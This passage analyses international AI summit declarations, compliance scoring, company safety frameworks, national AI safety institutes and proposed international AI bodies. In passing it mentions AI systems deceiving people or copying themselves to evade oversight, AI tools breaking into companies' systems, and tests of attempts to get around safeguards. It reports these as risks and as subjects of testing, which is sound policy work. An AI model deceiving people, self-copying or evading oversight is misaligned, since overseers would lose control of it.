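A government that stays out of one summit's declaration may still endorse the next. China stayed out of both Seoul texts but endorsed the Paris statement less than nine months later. The United States refused in Paris and endorsed in New Delhi. The coalitions did not create the present divide, because Kratsios had rejected global governance seven months before the September Call, in blunter terms than Vance had used in Paris.

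Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Paris principles would give Google and Meta a commercial reason to sign, whatever their government thought. But Washington could treat the condition as a trade barrier, which might harden its opposition.

The evidence suggests that coalition texts can attract middle-sized powers and some American companies. There is no sign yet that they have changed the position of the United States or China, though a few weeks is too short to expect that. A drafter who wants either country to be able to join later should keep the list of signatories open, avoid wording aimed at a particular country, and put the most contested demand in a separate text that others can decline without refusing the rest.

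The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be a clearer test of the coalition behind the Paris Call. If the Swiss hosts put "loss of control" in their draft and the United States objects, the coalition's governments will have to decide whether to defend a phrase they have already endorsed. If they drop it so that the United States will sign, the coalition will have changed little.

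## Checking whether a declaration was kept

No AI summit has appointed anybody to check whether governments kept its declaration. In Seoul, AI companies gave their own accounts of the safety measures they had taken since Bletchley, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Each new host has its own text to negotiate and little reason to audit the last one, so universities and campaign groups have done most of the checking.

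The basic method needs only a spreadsheet. A checker gives each promise in the text its own row and records who must act, what they must do, by when, and what evidence would show that they had done it. The checker then defines full, partial and no compliance before looking for the evidence, because it is otherwise too easy to choose a standard that fits the facts. A drafter can fill in the same columns before the summit, while there is still time to fix any gaps.

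### The Toronto scoring method

The most developed version of this method comes from the University of Toronto, where the G7 Research Group has published yearly scores since 1996 and the G20 Research Group since 2008. Both groups use the rules in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A sentence counts as a commitment only if it is a separate promise, precise enough to measure, politically binding, about the future, and binding on the governments making it.

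Whether a statement counts as a promise often depends on its verb. Statements using "commit", "will" or "intend to" normally count, while those using "note", "welcome" or "look forward to" do not. Toronto's analysts would probably not count any of the New Delhi Declaration's ten products as a promise, since governments only "take note of" or "recognize" them.

The analysts score each promise +1 if the government complied fully or nearly fully, 0 if it complied partially or its work is still in progress, and −1 if it failed to act or did the opposite. They average the scores and often convert the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. A government that had started work on every promise but finished none would therefore average 0, which converts to 50%.

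The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored 20 of the 148 commitments that G7 leaders made in Canada in June 2025. The average compliance score was 80%, compared with 92% for the 2024 summit and 96% for 2023. Two of the 20 commitments were specifically about AI. Leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, and to adopt AI for energy systems and supply chains. Each of these commitments scored 88%, because six of the eight members (the EU counts as one) got +1 and two got 0.

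Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* reports that the G7 has made 332 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum technology, 70 of them in 2025. The research group has assessed only 22 and found average compliance of 74%. That figure is best treated as approximate, because Scott also gives 72% as the lowest figure for any year and several figures above 90%, which are hard to reconcile with so low an average. The G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* gives average compliance of 70% for 13 of the 174 commitments the group counted from that summit.

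### Why the scores look so high

Analysts choose which promises to score, and the manual lets them favour those with reliable public information and those that governments can carry out within a year. Vague or slow promises are therefore more likely to go unscored. Neither of the two AI promises from 2025 was about safety. Shamir and Khullar (2025) observed in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from that summit's discussions. The 88% scores are almost no evidence of whether G7 governments keep promises on dangerous models.

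Easy promises also count as much as hard ones, even though a government can keep a promise to "sustain" a programme by leaving it alone. John Kirton, who wrote the manual's preface, has tried to correct for this by halving the scores of unambitious promises, which cut the 2025 summit's interim average from 75% to 61%. He then concludes that members complied much less with the unambitious promises, at 35% compared with 78% for the ambitious ones. Most of that gap comes from the adjustment, because the 35% must have been about 70% before halving.

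The lowest score in the 2025 report, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. Anyone can check whether a roadmap exists, and a government that promises something so easy to check is more likely to get a bad score than a government that promises to "support" a goal. Comparing two summits by their percentages could therefore favor the summit with the vaguer declaration.

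If analysts search thoroughly and find no evidence that a government kept a commitment, they give it a score of −1. This rule is reasonable for a public spending programme, but it can mislead for AI commitments, because a government that shares confidential test results with an ally would look as if it had done nothing.

The method also takes a lot of work. The full report on 20 promises and eight members is 671 pages long. With 90 countries on the New Delhi list, a checker would have to choose a few promises and a few governments, and explain the choice.

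### Eight clauses from three summits

The table applies the spreadsheet method to clauses from Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi. The Seoul wording comes from the copy published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

| Clause | Who must act | Deadline | Evidence that would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: "We look forward to meeting again in 2024" | "We"; no host named | 2024 | A meeting | Kept in May 2024 |
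| Bletchley: support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | All endorsers | None | None specified | Cannot be scored |
| Seoul leaders: "develop an international network among key partners" | The leaders; partners not named | None | A network | Kept in November 2024 |
| Seoul ministers: share "best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" | Safety institutes or "other relevant institutions" | None | None specified; any exchange would do | Cannot be scored |
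| Seoul ministers: identify thresholds for severe risk | All endorsers, with companies and others | Proposals before the Paris summit | Published proposals | No joint proposals known |
| Seoul ministers: "advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk" | All endorsers | None | New reports | Kept in 2025 and 2026 |
| New Delhi: "take note of" the charter on access to AI | Nobody | None | None | Nothing to score |
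| New Delhi: "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" | All endorsers | None | None | Nothing to score |

None of the eight clauses names a government or official who would have to explain a failure. Six have no deadline, and four have no evidence that could show whether they were kept. Only two have both a deadline and such evidence, and governments kept one of them. The declarations as a whole would probably do worse, since much of their text only states beliefs.

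The Toronto verb list would exclude the promise to meet again because "look forward to" is too weak. Yet governments kept that promise, and anyone could confirm this by checking the dates. For declarations this weakly worded, a checker should probably start with the date and the product and treat the verb as secondary.

### The scientific report

The most visible product of the summits is the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which countries agreed to support at Bletchley. An interim version appeared in May 2024, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* mentions. Ministers in Seoul then resolved to support further reports and said they expected the final version before the Paris summit. Bengio's team published it in time, in January 2025.

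In November 2025, the team published the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which covered technical safeguards and risk management. The next full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. This is close to the yearly schedule Britain had proposed.

Checking whether governments use the report is much harder. In Seoul, leaders affirmed their intention to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". A government that never used the report could say that doing so had not been appropriate. The New Delhi Declaration does not name the report. The report still came out, so keeping it separate from the declarations may have protected it when the summits' subject changed.

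The report's November 2025 update also covered other promises, summarising research that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They had done most on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and least on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model.

### The promise to identify thresholds

Ministers did worse at keeping their own most specific promise, the Seoul plan to identify thresholds for severe risk. They were to do this with companies, academics and civil society, and also to define the capabilities that could create such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

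The UK government made this sound firmer in its press release, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to "develop shared risk thresholds". In the adopted clause, ministers do not call the thresholds shared, and they describe the proposals only as an ambition. A checker has to score the adopted text, because otherwise governments would be judged on a promise made only in a press release.

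The ministers had already named two kinds of dangerous capability in the statement: giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance when an AI system deceives people or copies itself without permission. To turn these into thresholds, somebody still has to decide how much help is "meaningful" and which test result would show it.

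No joint proposals seem to have followed, in the Paris statement or elsewhere, which would score −1 for the group on the Toronto scale. A lenient scorer might give the EU a 0, because its Code of Practice asks developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes this rule and a similar one in California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. Under the Toronto rules, state laws can count towards a national government's score, so the United States might get credit for California's law.

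Both sets of rules largely let each company choose its threshold, so two developers can set different thresholds for the same danger. The ministers' proposals might have prevented this.

### What the companies published

The companies made the most checkable promise in Seoul. Sixteen of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and deciding what to do if it finds them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

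Four more companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders only "note" the companies' commitments, so governments had no duty to enforce them or to react if a company missed the deadline.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of the frameworks. The table, drawn from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows the position in March 2025, just after the deadline.

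| | Original 16 signatories | All 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 10 | 12 |
| Published only a related document (IBM and Samsung) | 2 | 2 |
| Published neither | 4 | 6 |

The six that had published neither were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The same six were still missing from METR's list in December 2025. They include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes, but the other three are from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

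The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies on what they had published by the deadline. Ten had failed to fulfil at least one part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Six got an F, and the best grade was a B−, for Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, summarises the same tracker as showing that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly did and six fell short. "Fully met" is generous, because The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds at every company, including those that had published all the required parts.

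When METR later reviewed the contents, it found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 frameworks, although the Seoul text had required every signatory to set them. Eleven of the 12, all but Cohere's, had conditions for halting development, deployment, or both.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. These are harsh standards for a young industry, and a low score does not prove that a company behaves recklessly, since the researchers graded documents, not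 conduct. But a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by adopting each other's practices.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. The Seoul text allows changes if the company explains them publicly, so a checker needs to save each version. Frameworks can change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026 and version 3.3 in May, and has since replaced that with version 3.4.

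Some of these voluntary documents now have legal force. Under a California law in effect since January 2026, large developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. It is unclear what would count as a violation, and a vague framework is harder to violate. Unless regulators set minimum requirements for what a framework contains, the law may give companies a reason to promise less.

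### How much credit the summits deserve

Anyone who thinks the summits achieved little can cite this record. Ministers missed their most specific target, eight of 20 companies did not publish the framework they had promised, and the New Delhi text contains almost nothing to check. Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments in Seoul but said formal regulation would have to back them up.

Defenders answer that the first texts in a new field should be judged by what they lead to. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, credits Bletchley with starting a consensus-building process that later summits continued. The summits also gave governments a regular scientific report, encouraged them to create national safety institutes, and helped to spread terms such as "frontier AI" and "capability threshold". A regulator can now compare one company's framework with another's,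 which was hardly possible in early 2023.

That defence is persuasive only if the summits caused these things. The Toronto manual avoids the question of cause, so a government that fulfils a promise by chance can still count as complying. This is sensible for checking whether governments did what they said, but it means a high score cannot show that the declaration made any difference.

The safety frameworks are a good test because their dates are public. The first appeared in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The Seoul summit could therefore have prompted at most the other nine frameworks.

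For those nine, the timing is quite strong evidence that the deadline had an effect. More than half of the 12 frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and METR had listed all 12 by March. So at least seven companies published in the first three months of the year, around the 10 February deadline, and none of the remaining signatories published one before December. Approaching EU rules might explain why companies were writing frameworks, but the deadline explains this pattern much better.

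Every company on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments, but this is weaker evidence that the commitments had an effect. Companies willing to write a framework were probably also more willing to promise one.

Evidence that a declaration changed behaviour is usually weaker for governments, because a minister who funds a testing programme may have planned it before the summit, or may be responding to voters or a rival's programme. The scientific report is an easier case, since it did not exist before Bletchley and governments agreed there to support it. For other actions, a checker can look for budget papers or laws that cite the declaration, and for plans that predate it. Drafters could make checking easier by adding this sentence: "At the next summit, each government will report what it has done under this declaration, and under which paragraph."

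## What national AI safety institutes are asked to do

Governments at the summits have called for testing, research and shared evidence, but the summits have no staff to do this work, so national AI safety institutes do much of it. Most institutes can examine a model and report their findings to a minister or the developer, but cannot make either act on them.

### From a taskforce to an institute

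Britain began with a temporary taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The government announced it in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. It later became the Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In September Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said he hoped it would grow into a permanent institution with an "international offer". He could have meant a body that several countries would run together, or a British one whose services other countries could use.

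The draft summit agenda that the Guardian saw in October did not settle the question. It referred to an "AI Safety Institute" that would allow scrutiny of frontier models on national security grounds. Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, then played down the idea of a joint body. He wrote on X that the aim was not "a single new international institution", because most countries would want their own capability, particularly for evaluating frontier models. Opponents of an international regulator still use a version of this reasoning, but Clifford was describing only the British plan for one summit, and he stressed in the same post that countries had to collaborate.

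Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October, and the United States announced its own at Bletchley a few days later. As the summit's chair, the UK government recorded that companies there had promised to work with other countries' institutes too, including the American one.

A national institute was quicker to set up than an international body because a government can create one without a treaty. It can also handle secrets more easily. To judge whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are hard, and few governments would share that knowledge with an organisation open to every state. But everybody outside the country has to take the institute's results on trust.

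### The roles and the powers they need

The table sets out what an institute needs for each part of its work.

| Role | Access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The unreleased model for days or weeks, ideally also a version without safeguards | None while companies cooperate; otherwise a right to demand the model |
| Testing after release | A customer account, or the model's weights if the developer publishes them | None, though the developer's terms may forbid attacks on its safeguards |
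| Research | Skilled staff, computing power and a range of models | None |
| Guidance and standards | Knowledge of how developers work | None for advice; a law or purchasing rule for anything binding |
| Advice to ministers | The institute's own results and companies' confidential information | None, though a duty on companies to report incidents would help |
| Exchange with other institutes | Permission to pass on what it knows | Agreements on handling company and state secrets |

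Testing before release is the most valuable of these roles, because a developer can still fix a fault before anyone exploits it. Testers usually look for dangerous capabilities and check whether the model's safeguards stop people from using them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and giving it that power would take legislation.

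The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements. The European Union is the exception, because its AI law lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses.

An institute can do research without legal power, but it needs people whom companies would pay more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's AI Security Institute with bringing top technical staff into government despite lower salaries. The institute says *Science* published its large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. It also makes Inspect, a free tool that runs a model through a set of tasks and scores the answers. Several other national institutes use Inspect.

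On guidance and standards, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with cars. American government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards. An AI safety institute can run the equivalent of a crash test and, with permission, publish the result, but it can only recommend a standard. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British government announced in late November 2026 that its institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. These will be proposals for discussion and will not bind anyone until governments adopt them.

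An institute without powers can still have a large effect by advising ministers. On 30 November the British institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had briefed him on the growing risks. They thought AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though they were "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

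Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027 that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so the letter was not his only source. Publishing it was still useful, because members of parliament can now ask him what he did about each warning.

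### What one evaluation found

A recent evaluation by the British institute compares how well open-weight and closed models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with enough computing power can use a copy, while closed models stay on their developers' servers.

The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it measured a gap of six to ten months. The two ranges overlap, so the change may be smaller than it looks. A model that does well on test tasks will also not necessarily succeed against a defended network.

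A minister can still use the result to estimate how long hospitals and power companies have to prepare. If a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack today, a free, downloadable model may have a similar ability in about half a year.

The British institute can report this gap but can do very little about it. It has no authority over the two developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which are both Chinese, so it cannot stop them from releasing their next models. It also cannot order a hospital to update its software, and nobody can recall the model copies that people have already downloaded.

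Institutes usually need a company's permission to test a model. They can test an open-weight model without permission once the weights are published, but by then it is too late to keep the model from the public.

### The international network and its joint tests

The leaders' statement of intent from Seoul led to a network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). All except Kenya had endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. China and India are not members.

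The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By the time of the change, neither the British nor the American member had "safety" in its own name, so the old title no longer fitted two of the most important participants. The new name also describes the members' joint work fairly accurately, since most of it concerns how to measure AI systems.

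The members have run three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers about a supplied text, and performance in several languages | A pilot that tried out the procedure for later exercises |
| February 2025 | Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards | The strength of safeguards varied by language and type of harm |
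| July 2025 | Singapore led tests of AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests of their hacking skills, using open and closed models | Mainly lessons about method; the testers did not set out to rank the models |

The second exercise shows most clearly why institutes might want to test together. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu or Kiswahili, and few institutes have staff who can check both. The testers had a second AI model grade the answers and people review them. The two did not always agree, and the AI grader's reliability varied by language. An institute that relied on AI grading in every language could therefore call a model safe in a language where it was not. The participants concluded that translations had to suit the local culture and that human graders needed clearer instructions.

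Test results for AI agents are harder to compare. An agent takes many steps to complete a task, such as opening files and sending messages, and a small difference in the tools that testers supply can decide whether it succeeds. If two institutes get different results, they first have to find out whether the model or the set-up caused the difference, which is a good reason to study methods before publishing scores.

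These exercises help institutes understand each other's results, which is a modest but necessary step if one country is ever to rely on another's tests. Members did not design them to decide whether a company could release a frontier model, and none of them did. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, alongside a major machine learning conference, and completed its first guidance document on best practice. Members also discussed the difficulties they had encountered in evaluating agents.

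### New names and narrower remits

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a change from the institute's launch at Bletchley, when the government had spoken of exploring "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

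However, the institute still works on more than the threat from attackers. Its persuasion experiments are relevant to misinformation, and the November letter was about losing control of AI systems. A change of name shows which subjects a government wants to emphasise, but the published work is a better guide to what the staff do.

The American institute has changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still had to test models for national security risks, but it also had to guard against foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome to American companies. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, ABC News reports. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

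It has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then became acting director.

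| Late 2026 | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | An acting director who also runs the parent body |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Evaluation results | Still publishes them | Has stopped publishing them |
| Right to demand a model | None | None |

The British budget in the table is an estimate from ABC News, which puts the American budget at about one-eighth of that. In its latest national budget, the British government added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but it has not said how much of this will go to the institute.

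In August Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that the centre is so small that it needs the president's attention, and that being closer to him could bring it more money. Both could be right, since a centre can gain influence inside the government while the public learns less from it.

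Some American testing has moved to the security agencies. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for access up to 30 days before the first trusted partners get it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it.

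US officials finalised voluntary AI safety tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The officials did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how they would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

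A government can keep the tasks in a hacking test secret and still publish who runs the test, how long it takes and whether a model passed. The tasks are worth keeping secret because publishing them could teach attackers something and let developers train their models to pass.

### When access depends on goodwill

The British institute can easily lose access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the American government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and added, "Because they’re American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute,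 according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The US government had reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. Although short by government standards, that is a long delay for a test that has to finish before a model's release.

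Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit their models before selling them there, which would stop a company from backing out on its own. Such a law would have helped less in September, when the obstacle was a request from the companies' own government. A company facing a British duty to share and an American request to wait might release the model later in Britain. A law would have more force in a larger market or if several countries passed the same one.

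Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access to new models. They want it to help private testing companies meet a recognised standard, and to study how one party could verify what another is doing with AI. They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly. This seems a sensible precaution, but it could not replace early access, because if the institute saw new models only when the public did, its warnings to ministers would come too late to affect a release.

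### Skill, independence and trust

Few countries could run such tests even with guaranteed access. The network has ten members, while 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. A small government may not be able to hire specialists in both AI and biological weapons, or to pay for the computing power.

Shared tools reduce the cost, and Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. This could work quite well for a country with no institute, but that country would still depend on Britain's judgement, and its officials would need to know enough to ask good questions about the results.

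Institutes also depend on the companies they examine, which supply the models and much of the information about them. The British institute, for instance, has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. A cooperative developer can save testers weeks of work, but an institute that wants early access to the next model has an incentive to be tactful about the current one. That incentive exists even though no public case seems to show a company cutting off an institute because of a harsh result. An institute could weaken it by promising in advance to publish a short account of every test.

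Private evaluators face similar doubts. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside testers, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the testers' independence and the state of the science. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) argues that giving evaluators access to a model does not by itself make their results useful. They may have too little time, or may test a different version from the one the company releases. A clause on independent testing should therefore specify the version to be tested, the time allowed and who may publish the findings.

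An institute's independence from ministers also matters. The British institute is part of the government, and in October 2026 it jointly issued the Cabinet Office's press release on the government's own measures, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This closeness helps get the prime minister to listen to the institute, but it also gives foreign governments reason to wonder whether the institute would publish a finding that contradicted him.

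The Federation of American Scientists makes a related criticism of the American system, arguing that nobody outside can catch a mistake if the same agency director sets the standard and decides who has met it. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the evaluations, since they do not depend on money from AI developers. The same problem could arise in Britain if the institute writes the new international standards and then tests companies against them.

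Rival states are the hardest to convince of an institute's findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an "honest broker" because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower. But Beijing may not see a close American ally as neutral, particularly after Washington interrupted the institute's access with a request. A Chinese official who doubts the British finding on GLM-5.2 can download the model and repeat the test, but would need the developer's permission, and probably Washington's, to check a finding on an unreleased American model.

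## What an international AI body would do

One of the main arguments for an international AI body is that a government might accept test results from an organisation it helps to run, even if it would distrust the same results from another country. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model can do harm in countries that had no say in how its home government regulated it, and that governments may regulate too little if they fear falling behind a rival.

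An international AI body might only publish a yearly report, or it might send inspectors into data centres or hold a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

### Seven functions and their models

Most proposals borrow from an existing organisation, which sometimes has less power than its admirers assume.

| Function | Model | What the model can do | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Review published research for governments | AI has a thinner literature, and models change within months |
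| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Set aviation rules and audit how states apply them, but not ground an airline | An aircraft has to land where officials can check it, while people can use a foreign model online |
| Certify or inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspect nuclear material and report breaches to its board, which can go to the UN Security Council | Nobody can copy uranium, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them |
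| Convene states in an emergency | World Health Organization (WHO) | Declare an international emergency and issue recommendations that bind nobody | Doctors can see an outbreak, but perhaps only the developer can see a dangerous model |
| Limit development | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Inspect chemical plants, and visit at short notice if a member asks | Training a dangerous model can look the same as training a useful one |
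| Develop AI jointly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Pool governments' money for machines that no single country would build | Companies already own the leading models and compete to sell them |
| Share benefits | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Negotiate bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries | AI needs electricity, chips and trained users, and is easier to misuse |

Ho and colleagues draw on most of these organisations, and a book hosted by Microsoft has chapters on several of them. Few designs cover emergencies in any detail. The WHO is the closest match for that role, though an imperfect one.

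The IAEA is probably the most famous model for an international AI body. In spring 2023, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). But governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, 12 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the agency's inspectors their main task. The treaty also doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept full inspections. An AI body with the same exemption for the leading powers would miss most frontier models.

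### Assessing the science

A Commission on Frontier AI is the least demanding of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues describe. Its experts would review the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks and write an account that governments could share. The IPCC does this for the climate, and for one recent assessment 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives and scientists go through the IPCC's key documents line by line, and any change has to fit the underlying scientific report. The panel aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

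Ho and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for AI. Climate scientists could rely on an established discipline when governments disliked their findings, but AI experts still disagree on basic questions, such as whether AI could cause human extinction. A commission with members from everywhere would have more legitimacy but might agree on less. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that smaller, less formal panels may be more useful. The scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, is close to this model.

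### Standards, certification and inspection

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would go further by setting safety standards and helping countries apply them. It might also monitor compliance, and the paper describes three ways to do this, from least to most intrusive. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could review whether each state had adopted good rules. Or its staff could search for large data centres and inspect them. Governments would find each option harder to accept than the one before.

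The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is a fairly successful precedent for international review of national rules. It cannot fine countries, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks become wary of doing business there. Many states that are not full members follow its standards because they see an advantage in doing so.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would certify states rather than companies. To be certified, a state would have to meet international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Each certified state would license domestic firms that wanted to train large models, and companies that rent out computing power could turn away firms without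 a licence.

The organisation checks the regulators, which keeps most foreign inspectors out of company laboratories. The trade rule is the weak point because it depends on the United States and China. If both joined, nearly every other country would have to follow, but if both stayed out, the certified countries would have to give up either the best models or the rule.

Another difficulty is that standards bodies with many members tend to work slowly, while the definition of a "frontier" model can be out of date within a year. Ho and colleagues think a small group of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first, though it may then struggle to bring in other states.

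### Joint laboratories and shared benefits

An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, would bring leading researchers together to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. The project would need access to companies' best models, which companies might refuse for fear of having them copied. Ho and colleagues point out that some of the work needs less access. Researchers can design tests using the same access as ordinary customers, and those who study a model's inner workings need its weights but can often use an older model. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need their work.

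In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much more radical idea, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do at least what people can across nearly all intellectual tasks. Governments would run the consortium together, and nobody else could train models above a certain size. The comparison with CERN makes MAGIC sound more familiar than it is, because CERN has no such monopoly.

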